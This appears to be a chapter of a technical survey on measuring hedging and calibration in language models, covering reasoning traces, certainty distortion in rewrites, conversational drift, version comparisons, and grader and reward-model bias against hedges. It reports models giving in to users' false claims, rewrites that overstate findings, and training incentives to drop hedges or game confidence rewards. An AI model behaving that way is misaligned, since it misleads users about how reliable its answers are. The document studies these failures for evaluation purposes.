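The length of a model's reasoning predicts errors on some benchmarks but not others. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that on Omni-MATH, each extra 1,000 words was associated with a 6.2% loss of accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude, but length did not predict accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam.

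In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), four models labelled what teachers said in mathematics lessons, for example as "restating" a student's idea, and gave a short reason for each label. These reasons are justifications of the labels, not traces of the work that led to them. A classifier given only the words of the reasons could tell right labels from wrong ones 81% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing the more common outcome.

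The model's reasons for wrong labels were usually longer and contained more tentative words. But the classifier seems to have drawn much of its information from the content of the reasons. For the label "restating", "verbatim" predicted that the label was right and "rephrase" predicted that it was wrong, because a teacher who rephrases an idea isn't repeating it. One example of supposed hedging is also doubtful. The model wrote that a teacher was clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume", where "might" is part of the idea being discussed in the classroom and doesn't express doubt about the label.

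### Doubt or difficulty?

Hedge-free traces might be more accurate only because they are short and come from easy questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 300-word traces and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard questions with 3,000-word traces and gets 70 right. It hedges at random, on average once per 1,000 words. About 93% of its hedge-free traces would be right, compared with about 75% of the traces that contain hedges.

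About 74 of the short traces and five of the long ones would then have no hedge. The traces without hedges would be right 93% of the time and those with hedges 75%, which is close to what Pandey and colleagues found. Yet within each group of questions, hedges would not help predict which answers were wrong.

Two results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On average, the hedge-to-verify ratio predicted errors better than length did, although the gap came mostly from the full traces. Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty and found that length still predicted errors within each level. But an AI model assigned the levels, and problems at the same level can differ in how hard they are for a particular model.

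A better test is to ask the same question many times and compare the error rates of traces with and without hedges, because the question is then equally difficult in both groups. Comparing traces of similar length would rule out length as an explanation. Pandey and colleagues report neither comparison.

Nyandwi and colleagues compared answers to the same problem. They sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 mathematics problems, and had GPT-4o mark whether each trace expressed doubt. The table shows how much more often traces with a given behaviour were right than other traces for the same problem.

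| Behaviour in the trace | Reasoning version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt | +0.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Corrects an earlier step | +26.7 points | +7.8 points |

For the reasoning version, expressing doubt made almost no difference to accuracy. Across different questions and models, by contrast, text-only responses that expressed doubt were right 13.9 percentage points less often than those that didn't. Question difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the link between doubt and errors in reasoning traces. Larger reasoning models also expressed doubt less often on the same benchmark, as one would expect if the questions were easier for them.

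The judge had the correct answer when it labelled the traces. This could have inflated the figure for self-correction, because a correction is easier to recognise when it leads to the right answer. The bias is less of a problem for the result on doubt, because it should have made that number negative, and the number was near zero.

The result still doesn't settle the question for SELFDOUBT, which also counts checks and finds hedges by matching phrases. Only 4.3% of the traces from Qwen3 4B in that study had no hedge, so most questions would need far more than eight samples to produce a hedge-free trace. GPT OSS 20B would be a better model for the test because 30.2% of its traces had no hedge.

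Even if hedges only indicate how difficult a question is, they can help a user decide which questions to check, since hard questions produce more errors. But they would not help the user choose the best of several answers to the same question, or catch errors on questions that are easy for the model.

### When the provider summarises the reasoning

Many commercial services show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. A hedge can then be missing because the full trace had none or because the summary left it out. Summarising removed most of the conversational hedges from the Japanese video transcripts discussed earlier, and traces are full of similar language.

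| Model | Text | Share with no hedge | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

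More than half of the summaries from Claude and Grok had no hedge, compared with at most 30% of the full traces from any model. The summaries and full traces come from different models, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to summarising. To find out, a researcher could summarise the full traces of an open-weight model and score both versions.

Gemini is the exception. Only seven of its 775 summaries had no hedge, and four of those seven answers (57.1%) were right. That accuracy figure means little, because the sample is tiny and the annotator attributed all three errors to faulty grading or answer keys. The main problem is that a rule for accepting hedge-free answers would almost never apply to Gemini.

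Pandey and colleagues blame the sparse wording of Gemini's summaries, which gave them few phrases to build lists from. They also used their lowest cut-off for counting a phrase as a hedge with Gemini, so its list may include words that have little to do with doubt. That alone could explain why nearly every summary contains a phrase from the list.

A general list of hedges isn't a good substitute for a fitted one. When Pandey and colleagues used only the seed words on Claude's MMLU-Pro summaries, the AUROC of the ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.70. The lists therefore need to fit the summaries as well as the model. If a provider changes how it writes summaries, the share of summaries without hedges could change even if the model's reasoning hasn't. Training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning could also remove the hedges without removing the errors.

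## Measuring change across rewrites, conversations and versions

Suppose a chatbot hedges 20% of its answers in spring and 10% in autumn. It may have become overconfident, or its answers may have become more reliable and need less hedging. A hedge count can't distinguish the two, so a test for epistemic drift has to measure both how the answers are worded and how accurate or well supported they are, before and after.

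### When fewer hedges are not drift towards overconfidence

Version A of a model answers 100 questions. It hedges 20 answers and gets 30 wrong, including 10 of the hedged ones. Version B answers the same questions, hedges 10 and gets 15 wrong, including 4 of the hedged ones. Version C also hedges 10 answers but gets 30 wrong.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 20 | 10 | 10 |
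| Wrong answers | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Hedged answers that were wrong | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 20 of 80 (25%) | 11 of 90 (12%) | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| ECE, reading a hedge as 0.70 and a plain answer as 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.225 |

A chart of hedging rates would show the same fall from version A to B as from A to C. But B's unhedged answers are wrong about half as often as A's, and its hedges identify errors as well as A's do. B's wording matches its accuracy better than A's did, while C's matches slightly worse.

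Hedging in a rewrite should be judged against the source, not against whether the claim is true. A rewrite that changes "the drug may help" to "the drug helps" has drifted even if the drug does help. If a new trial appears between two editions of a summary, the wording ought to change, so an unchanged hedging score could be a sign of drift.

### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of rewriting so far. If c(x) is the certainty that text x expresses, from 0 to 1, the change from an original x_o to a model's version x_M is

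δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ isn't zero. It is the sum of the share in which certainty rose and the share in which it fell.

Nobody can observe c(x), so they estimated the sign of δ directly, using the pairwise judge described earlier, GPT-5.4 mini. They converted its combined verdict on each rewrite to a score from −2 (the original is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

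To validate the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 pairs of texts on the same five-point scale. Each person judged 20 pairs, giving about 11 judgements per pair. Agreement between people was low (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), so the researchers compared each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.34 for a person and 0.47 for the judge, so the judge was closer to the consensus than a typical person. A correlation of 0.47 is still moderate, and it supports using the judge to estimate rates over hundreds of rewrites more than it supports relying on any single verdict.

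The researchers also trained a classifier on human ratings of certainty. Like the older classifiers, it scored each text alone and barely registered increases in certainty. Its correlation with the consensus was about 0.16 lower than the judge's.

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased all of these sentences. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist would, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

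| Share of rewrites that changed certainty | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

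Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often for scientific findings, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

Some movement towards the middle is unavoidable, because sentences that are already very tentative or very firm have little room to become more so. If that were the only cause, models would weaken firm sentences as often as they strengthened tentative ones. On the scientific findings, however, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the most tentative sentences and weakened 20% to 50% of the firmest.

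Compression explains part of the rise in certainty, since hedges are easy to cut and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain. But several models raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites whose length was within one word of the original. Larger models weren't reliably better at preserving the original certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 55.7% of news rewrites, fewer than Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, slightly more than nano.

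The headline figure of 75% depends heavily on what counts as a change, as the results for news rewriting show:

| Text and measure | Share with changed certainty |
|---|---|
| Model rewrites, any change the judge detected | 44% to 75% |
| Model rewrites, only changes the judge called clear | 4% to 16% |
| Model rewrites, scored by the trained classifier | 29% to 42% |
| News written by people, any change the judge detected | 24% |

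Most of the changes were therefore slight. The figure for journalists suggests that models do more than copy the conventions of science journalism, although the journalists had different goals and more context than a single sentence.

The judge's results also need a baseline for false alarms. In the early test on equally certain pairs, which used a simpler prompt with three options, the judge rated nine of the 100 new versions as more certain and four as less certain. If it made errors at a similar rate in the main experiment, they could account for about 13 percentage points of each figure, with more false increases than false decreases. Errors on that scale make little difference to a rate of 75%, but the 12.5% for GPT-5.4 nano's simplified X-ray sentences might be entirely noise.

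### Repeated rewriting

Text is often rewritten more than once, for example from a report into a summary and then into an email. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original.

Most of the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but the change in X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. The share of cases in which certainty had fallen stayed roughly level for all the models, and below 15% for four of the five. Random errors would have increased both shares, so growth in only one suggests a real bias. One sentence went from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" to saying that effusions "may be present" and then that they "are present". Each step is small enough that a reader who sees only the previous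 version could let it pass.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models may have had more hedging to remove. They were also not typical, because the researchers chose half of them for sounding uncertain. Measuring how often a hospital's software distorts reports would require a random sample of that hospital's reports. When models rewrote whole sets of findings instead of single sentences, the judge found changes in only 2% to 5% of the matched sentences, but nobody has yet checked that version of the judge against human ratings.

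The researchers tried to reduce distortion by adding instructions to the prompt to preserve the meaning, preserve the degree of certainty and not hallucinate. Averaged across models, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. About 40% of the rewrites were still distorted, but increases and decreases in certainty had become about equally common. An evaluator who averaged all the scores from −2 to 2 could therefore get a result near zero and conclude that the instructions had worked.

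### When a meaning check approves the change

Many people who use models to rewrite text have another model check that the meaning is intact. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether such checks notice a change in certainty. The study made one change in each of 80 passages, such as "some streams" to "all streams" or "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Every change altered the meaning. Four models then judged whether each new passage preserved the meaning of the original.

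In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, Gemma 4 31B reworded everything except the sentence with the planted change. A third condition used the same reworded passages but gave the judge a short checklist that included negation, possibility, frequency and scope.

| Changed passages that the judge wrongly approved | Rest unchanged | Rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
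|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Among the passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewording raised wrongful approval by 23 to 60 percentage points. No judge approved an unchanged passage and then rejected its reworded version. The judges sometimes identified the change but still approved it. DeepSeek rejected a passage when the only edit was from "often" to "always", but approved the reworded version, calling the same edit "minor". It rejected the reworded version when given the checklist.

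This is a serious problem for anyone who screens rewrites with a general question about meaning, because rewrites reword the text. Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the reworded passages and found that the rewording may have introduced other changes in 20 of them, but such changes should have made the judges more likely to reject a passage. A judge with the checklist might also reject many good paraphrases. Kaliutau's test can't rule this out, because the only harmless change he included was an added heading.

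### Conversations

A model's wording can change over a conversation because the user supplies new evidence, because the user pushes back, or because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Only the first is a good reason to become more or less certain about a fact. According to *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), there has been little research on whether a model's confidence stays calibrated over a conversation. The three studies below each cover part of the problem.

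**A model's own earlier answers.** Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether models become more or less confident when they build on their own answers. He asked each of three models 15 questions and followed each question with four neutral requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" As a control, he also asked each question five times in separate conversations.

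The study measured confidence as a number the model stated, so it provides no direct evidence about hedges. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points between the first turn and the fifth (p = 0.029). GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, both small enough to be chance. Claude's fall came almost entirely from five open-ended questions, on which its confidence dropped by 9.4 points. None of the models' confidence changed on factual questions.

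The study did measure accuracy, and it reports the ECE at each turn:

| ECE by turn or attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| Claude, separate conversations | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Gemini, one conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Gemini, separate conversations | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
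| GPT-5.2, one conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.2, separate conversations | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

Harshavardhan concludes that calibration naturally improves when a model is asked a question again and that long conversations prevent this. But the control can't show natural improvement, because no information carries over between its separate conversations. The model's second attempt should be no better calibrated than its first, so something else must have caused the fall from 0.327 to 0.005.

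Inconsistent grading is a likely cause. A model that is nearly certain of all 15 answers would have an ECE of about 0.33 if the grader marked five of them wrong, and about zero if the grader marked them all right. Five of the questions were open-ended, with no single correct answer. If the grader marked those answers differently on different attempts, the ECE would vary by similar amounts. The control was still useful because, without it, the ECE of 0.629 for GPT-5.2 would look like strong evidence of drift.

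*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) measured hedging in 20-turn debates between pairs of models on controversial topics. Usually, one model was told to support a statement and the other to oppose it. An AI judge scored each turn. Between the first three turns and the last three, hedging fell from 0.387 to 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of each turn given to rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061.

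The study didn't measure accuracy, and most of these topics had no answer key, so it shows a large change in hedging but can't show whether the models became overconfident. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because when different models debated each other, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions on a questionnaire about the topic. A model that gives up a strong position and also stops hedging hasn't clearly become more confident. Polite concessions such as "that may be true, but" may have become unnecessary, or the model may be making fewer claims that could take a hedge, since late turns were also much more positive in tone.

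The models also influenced each other's style. Claude Haiku, for example, led its partners to comment more on the conversation itself. Anyone comparing two versions of a model in conversation should therefore give both the same partner or, ideally, the same fixed script.

**Pressure from a user.** In *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), a user insists on a wrong answer to a question about an image. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so they could track correctness throughout. When the pressure came in a second turn, the five models switched to the user's wrong answer in 11% (Grok 4.2) to 54% (Mistral Small 4) of cases.

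None of the types of pressure was a neutral request to think again. Some models might have changed a few answers even without pressure, especially on the yes-or-no questions about pathology images, where any change of answer matches the user's claim.

The researchers also sorted cases by where the model's reasoning first moved towards the user's answer, and collected phrases typical of each stage.

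| Drift category | What changes first | Typical phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Visual evidence | The description of the image | "examining the image more carefully" |
| Reasoning | The steps from the image to the answer | "reconsidering my earlier reasoning" |
| Uncertainty | The model doubts itself because of the user's claim | "I may have been wrong" |
| User belief | The model treats the user's claim as a reason to change | "acknowledging your correction" |
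| Answer | Only the final answer | "I will change my previous answer" |

How the drift began depended heavily on the type of question. When models misread clocks under pressure, it nearly always began with the description of the image. On questions about racial stereotypes, it mostly began with deference to the user. These results are exploratory because agreement on the categories was weak (kappa between 0.28 and 0.48).

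Only the uncertainty category requires a hedge under the researchers' definitions. "I stand corrected" is a firm statement, and a model can use it when replacing a right answer with a wrong one. A hedge count would then show no loss of confidence, or even a gain, as accuracy fell.

In a separate analysis, Islam and colleagues searched the reasoning for sentences similar to 57 such phrases. In the two-turn conversations, the average category of phrase turned up in about 45% of the traces where the model gave in to the user and 36% of those where it didn't. A yes-or-no signal with that gap has an AUROC of about 0.55. This is probably an overestimate, because they chose the similarity cut-off that gave the largest gap. When the pressure came in the first message, the gap was close to zero.

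### Comparing versions of a model

Two runs of the same model rarely give identical results, so a difference between versions means little until a researcher knows how much a single version varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a well-known comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over time in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Kaplan's study is about harmful tendencies such as seeking resources, but its design also suits hedging well.

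One researcher tested his measure of change the way laboratories check a scale. They weigh the same object twice, weigh objects of known mass, and then state the smallest difference the scale can detect. He first compared two independent samples from the same model, which should show no difference. He then fine-tuned models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from 0% to 100%. His measure could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the model rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

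Kaplan also argues that a judge needn't be perfect to detect change, because errors that stay the same before and after cancel. This is only partly true for hedging. Suppose the true number of hedged answers falls from 20 to 10. A detector that wrongly flags five extra answers each time reports 25 and 15, which is the right difference but looks like a 40% fall instead of 50%. A detector that misses a fifth of the hedged answers reports 16 and 8, so the ratio is right but the difference is too small. If the new version expresses doubt in phrases that the detector doesn't detect, the errors change with the version and don't cancel.

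He found that with reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B's answers showed almost no sign of the harmful training until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A change in hedging could also appear in only one setting, so it makes sense to test both.

### Designing a drift test

A sound test of drift in hedging has six steps.

1. **Use the same items.** Both versions should get the same questions in the same words, with the same system prompt and reasoning setting. Small differences in wording matter. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), models lost 18.5% of the correct answers they had been most confident about when the problem was reworded without changing its meaning. If the test includes paraphrases, both versions should get all of them, and the analysis should count the paraphrases of one question as a single item.
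2. **Freeze the detector.** Save all the text and score it with the same word list, classifier weights or dated judge model. If the detector has to change, score the old text again. Check precision and recall on a hand-labelled sample from each version.
3. **Choose a reference.** For answers to factual questions, this is an answer key. For rewrites, it is the source sentence, placed next to the new one. For conversations, it is correctness at each turn, along with a record of whether the user supplied any real evidence.
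4. **Test for false alarms and known changes.** Compare two runs of the old version to see how large a difference arises by chance. Then remove the hedges from 5%, 10% and 20% of its answers and find the smallest change that the measure detects.
5. **Report both directions.** Give the number of items that gained a hedge and the number that lost one. For rewrites, give increases and decreases in certainty separately.
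6. **Repeat the runs and compare item by item.** Several answers to each question show how much of the difference comes from sampling.

The fifth and sixth steps can change the conclusion about versions A and B. Hedging fell from 20 answers to 10, but that net change fits different patterns:

| | Lost a hedge | Gained a hedge | Net change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one-way | 13 | 3 | −10 | 0.02 |
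| Both ways | 18 | 8 | −10 | 0.08 |

The p-values come from an exact McNemar test, which uses only the items that changed and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. The first pattern is fairly good evidence that the new version hedges less. The second could more easily be noise, and comparing two runs of version A would help show whether it is. If 8 answers lost a hedge and 8 gained one between those runs, much of the switching in the second pattern is ordinary variation.

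The fall in the error rate of unhedged answers, from 25% to 12%, is also uncertain. If we treat the two groups as independent samples, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 24 percentage points. Version B's unhedged answers are probably more reliable than version A's, but 100 questions are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

A finding of "no change" also needs a confidence interval. If 8 of 100 answers lose a hedge and 8 gain one, the net change is zero, but the 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. If the old version hedged 20% of its answers, the new one could hedge anywhere from 12% to 28%. With 1,000 questions and the same rate of switching, the interval narrows to about 2.5 points either way.

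## How graders and preference training change hedging

A new version of a model can hedge less than the old one without being any more accurate, because the benchmarks, AI judges or reward models used to score its answers during development gave higher scores to unhedged ones. These scoring methods don't all affect wording in the same way.

### Why guessing pays on a benchmark

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and an abstention earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever the model believes about the answer. The proof is trivial, but such marking is very common. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro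 and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 that the prompt states openly. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

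p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model maximises its score by answering when its confidence exceeds t and abstaining when it is lower. For t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and for t = 0.75 it costs 3. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
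|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

No single confidence threshold suits every question, because some errors do more harm than others. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example that a wrong figure for a lift's capacity is more harmful than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues accept that setting penalties to match real harms is impractical. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the prompt states it, because one model can then be the best at every threshold.

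The lecture also described an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. All four abstained more often when the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining. Their knowledge was the same in both conditions, so how often a model says "I don't know" depends partly on how it is told its answers will be scored.

The proof covers only abstentions, though, and a hedged answer is still an answer. A grader that checks only the fact gives "It opened in 1932" and "It probably opened in 1932" the same mark. Right-or-wrong marking should therefore lead models to guess instead of refusing, but it doesn't determine whether they hedge those guesses.

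Grading that gives no credit for abstaining can distort a hedging measure. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it abstains on the other 30, and about 76 if it guesses, with about 24 wrong answers. If the model switched from abstaining to guessing, a measure that counts "I don't know" as a hedge would show hedging falling from 30% to zero. A measure that leaves out abstentions would show no change, even though the error rate among attempted answers rose from zero to about 24%. With a penalty of 1 point per error, abstaining would still score 70, but guessing would score about 52.

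### When the judge marks down a hedge

An AI judge that marks answers right or wrong can react to an answer's hedging as well as its facts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this with 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing had given to factual questions. GPT-4o added either a hedge or a booster to each answer, and people checked that the new versions read naturally. Five AI judges then saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and marked that version correct or incorrect. The table covers GPT-4's 844 correct answers.

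| Share of right answers marked as right | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

The same bias against hedged answers looks like an improvement when the answers are wrong. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's unhedged wrong answers and 87.2% of the hedged ones, because it rejected more hedged answers whether they were right or wrong. Tests of a judge should therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately.

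Human judges were almost unaffected by the added phrases. Nine people marked 100 of the answers, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for answers with boosters and 87.0% for hedged ones. A sample of this size could miss a difference of about five percentage points, but not one as large as GPT-4o's. However, some of the added phrases were close to refusals, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", so a strict AI judge might reasonably hesitate over them.

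Hedges can affect the same judge much more on one task than on another. They barely changed Llama 3 70B's judgments when it had a reference answer. But when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0% when only the correct response contained a hedge. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by just 5 points on that task. In another test, Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger GPT model's outputs to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to the stronger model's outputs reduced this to 22.8%.

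These five judges are now old, and the larger Llama model was more robust than the smaller one, so newer judges might be expected to do better. A later study still found a penalty. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven models score answers to job interview questions. Each answer came in a hedged and a confident version with the same content. The confident versions averaged 3.276 on a five-point scale and the hedged ones 2.610, which is about 20% lower. (The paper's abstract says 25.6%, which is roughly the gap as a share of the lower score.)

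The interview result is weaker evidence of a fault in the judges, because interview answers have no answer key and human interviewers also often take hedging as a sign of uncertainty. The result does show that wording alone can lower a judge's overall rating.

A judge biased against hedged answers can make hedging look like a sign of error when it isn't. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right and hedges 20% of both its right and wrong answers. The true AUROC is 0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects some of the 120 hedged right answers but marks everything else correctly, the measured AUROC rises above 0.5.

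| Hedged right answers that the judge rejects | Apparent AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 19%, as with GPT-4o's drop | 0.54 |
| 47%, as with Llama 3 8B's drop | 0.59 |

The last figure is higher than the 0.57 from the five-model test described earlier, even though these hedges carry no information. The simplest protection is to extract the bare answer and give the judge only that. If that isn't possible, a researcher can add hedges to 100 right and 100 wrong answers and count how many verdicts change in each direction.

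### Preference data and reward models

Developers usually train chatbots on people's choices as well as on answer keys. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the chatbot can raise its reward by dropping hedges, even from answers it is unsure of.

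Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a penalty for hedging in a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions about capital cities with replies that used common openings such as "I think it's". Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies with boosters (expressions of confidence) 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. The reward model scored boosters well below plain statements, so it did not favour confident language as such.

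Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause in the human preference data behind that model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. These data can't establish the paper's conclusion that people are biased against uncertainty. If writers hedge more when they are wrong, a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject more hedged texts. The test of the reward model is better evidence of a penalty for the wording itself.

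More recent reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared answers beginning "The answer is…" with answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. They measured how often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one, and how far that accuracy fell when only the right answer was hedged.

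| Reward model | Fall in accuracy, in points | Fall after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (the one Zhou and colleagues tested) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

The average fall was 22.6 points. On school mathematics, Skywork Llama 8B, which led a major ranking of reward models at the time, scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged version higher in 0.7% of cases. Training a chatbot against this reward model would give it almost no incentive to express doubt about a mathematics answer.

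The table may overstate how much the bias has grown since the OpenAssistant model, because that model was close to guessing on some of these tasks even with plain answers and so had less accuracy to lose. The penalty for hedging also varies by subject. On one set of general-knowledge questions, AllenAI's model scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 62.6% of the time.

The correction works on the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations separately for hedged and plain answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. This nearly eliminated the penalty, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

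The corrected models also responded to hedges more sensibly. On MMLU, Skywork Llama 8B originally scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version about 99% of the time, whether or not it could distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. After the correction, it scored the plain version higher 65.4% of the time when it could distinguish them and 33.7% of the time when it couldn't. The reward model evidently contained some information about its own reliability that the bias against hedging had hidden.

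Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so the effect on hedging is unknown. Some developers instead use rewards that depend on the model's stated confidence, but these rewards can be gamed in other ways.

### What this means for comparing models

Two models may hedge at different rates because they were trained with different reward models rather than because their knowledge differs. Comparing models from different developers can't separate the two explanations, because both training and knowledge differ.

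Comparing one model at different stages of training better isolates the effect of training. Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-3 and Llama 2 models from before and after RLHF. The earlier models used more hedges than boosters, while the later ones did the reverse. This suggests that RLHF changed the wording, but it doesn't show whether the models' knowledge changed too. The effect may not be universal, since the match between wording and confidence hardly changed over three stages of training in the test of Tulu 3 described earlier.

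A better check holds the answers fixed as well as the questions. It has five steps.

1. **Get both versions.** Use the model from just before preference training and the one from just after. A raw base model is a poor starting point because it may not answer questions in the same format.
2. **Ask both the same questions.** Keep the prompt and settings the same, and count abstentions separately.
3. **Keep the questions on which both give the same answer.** Accuracy on these is then identical by design, so better answers can't explain a change in hedging.
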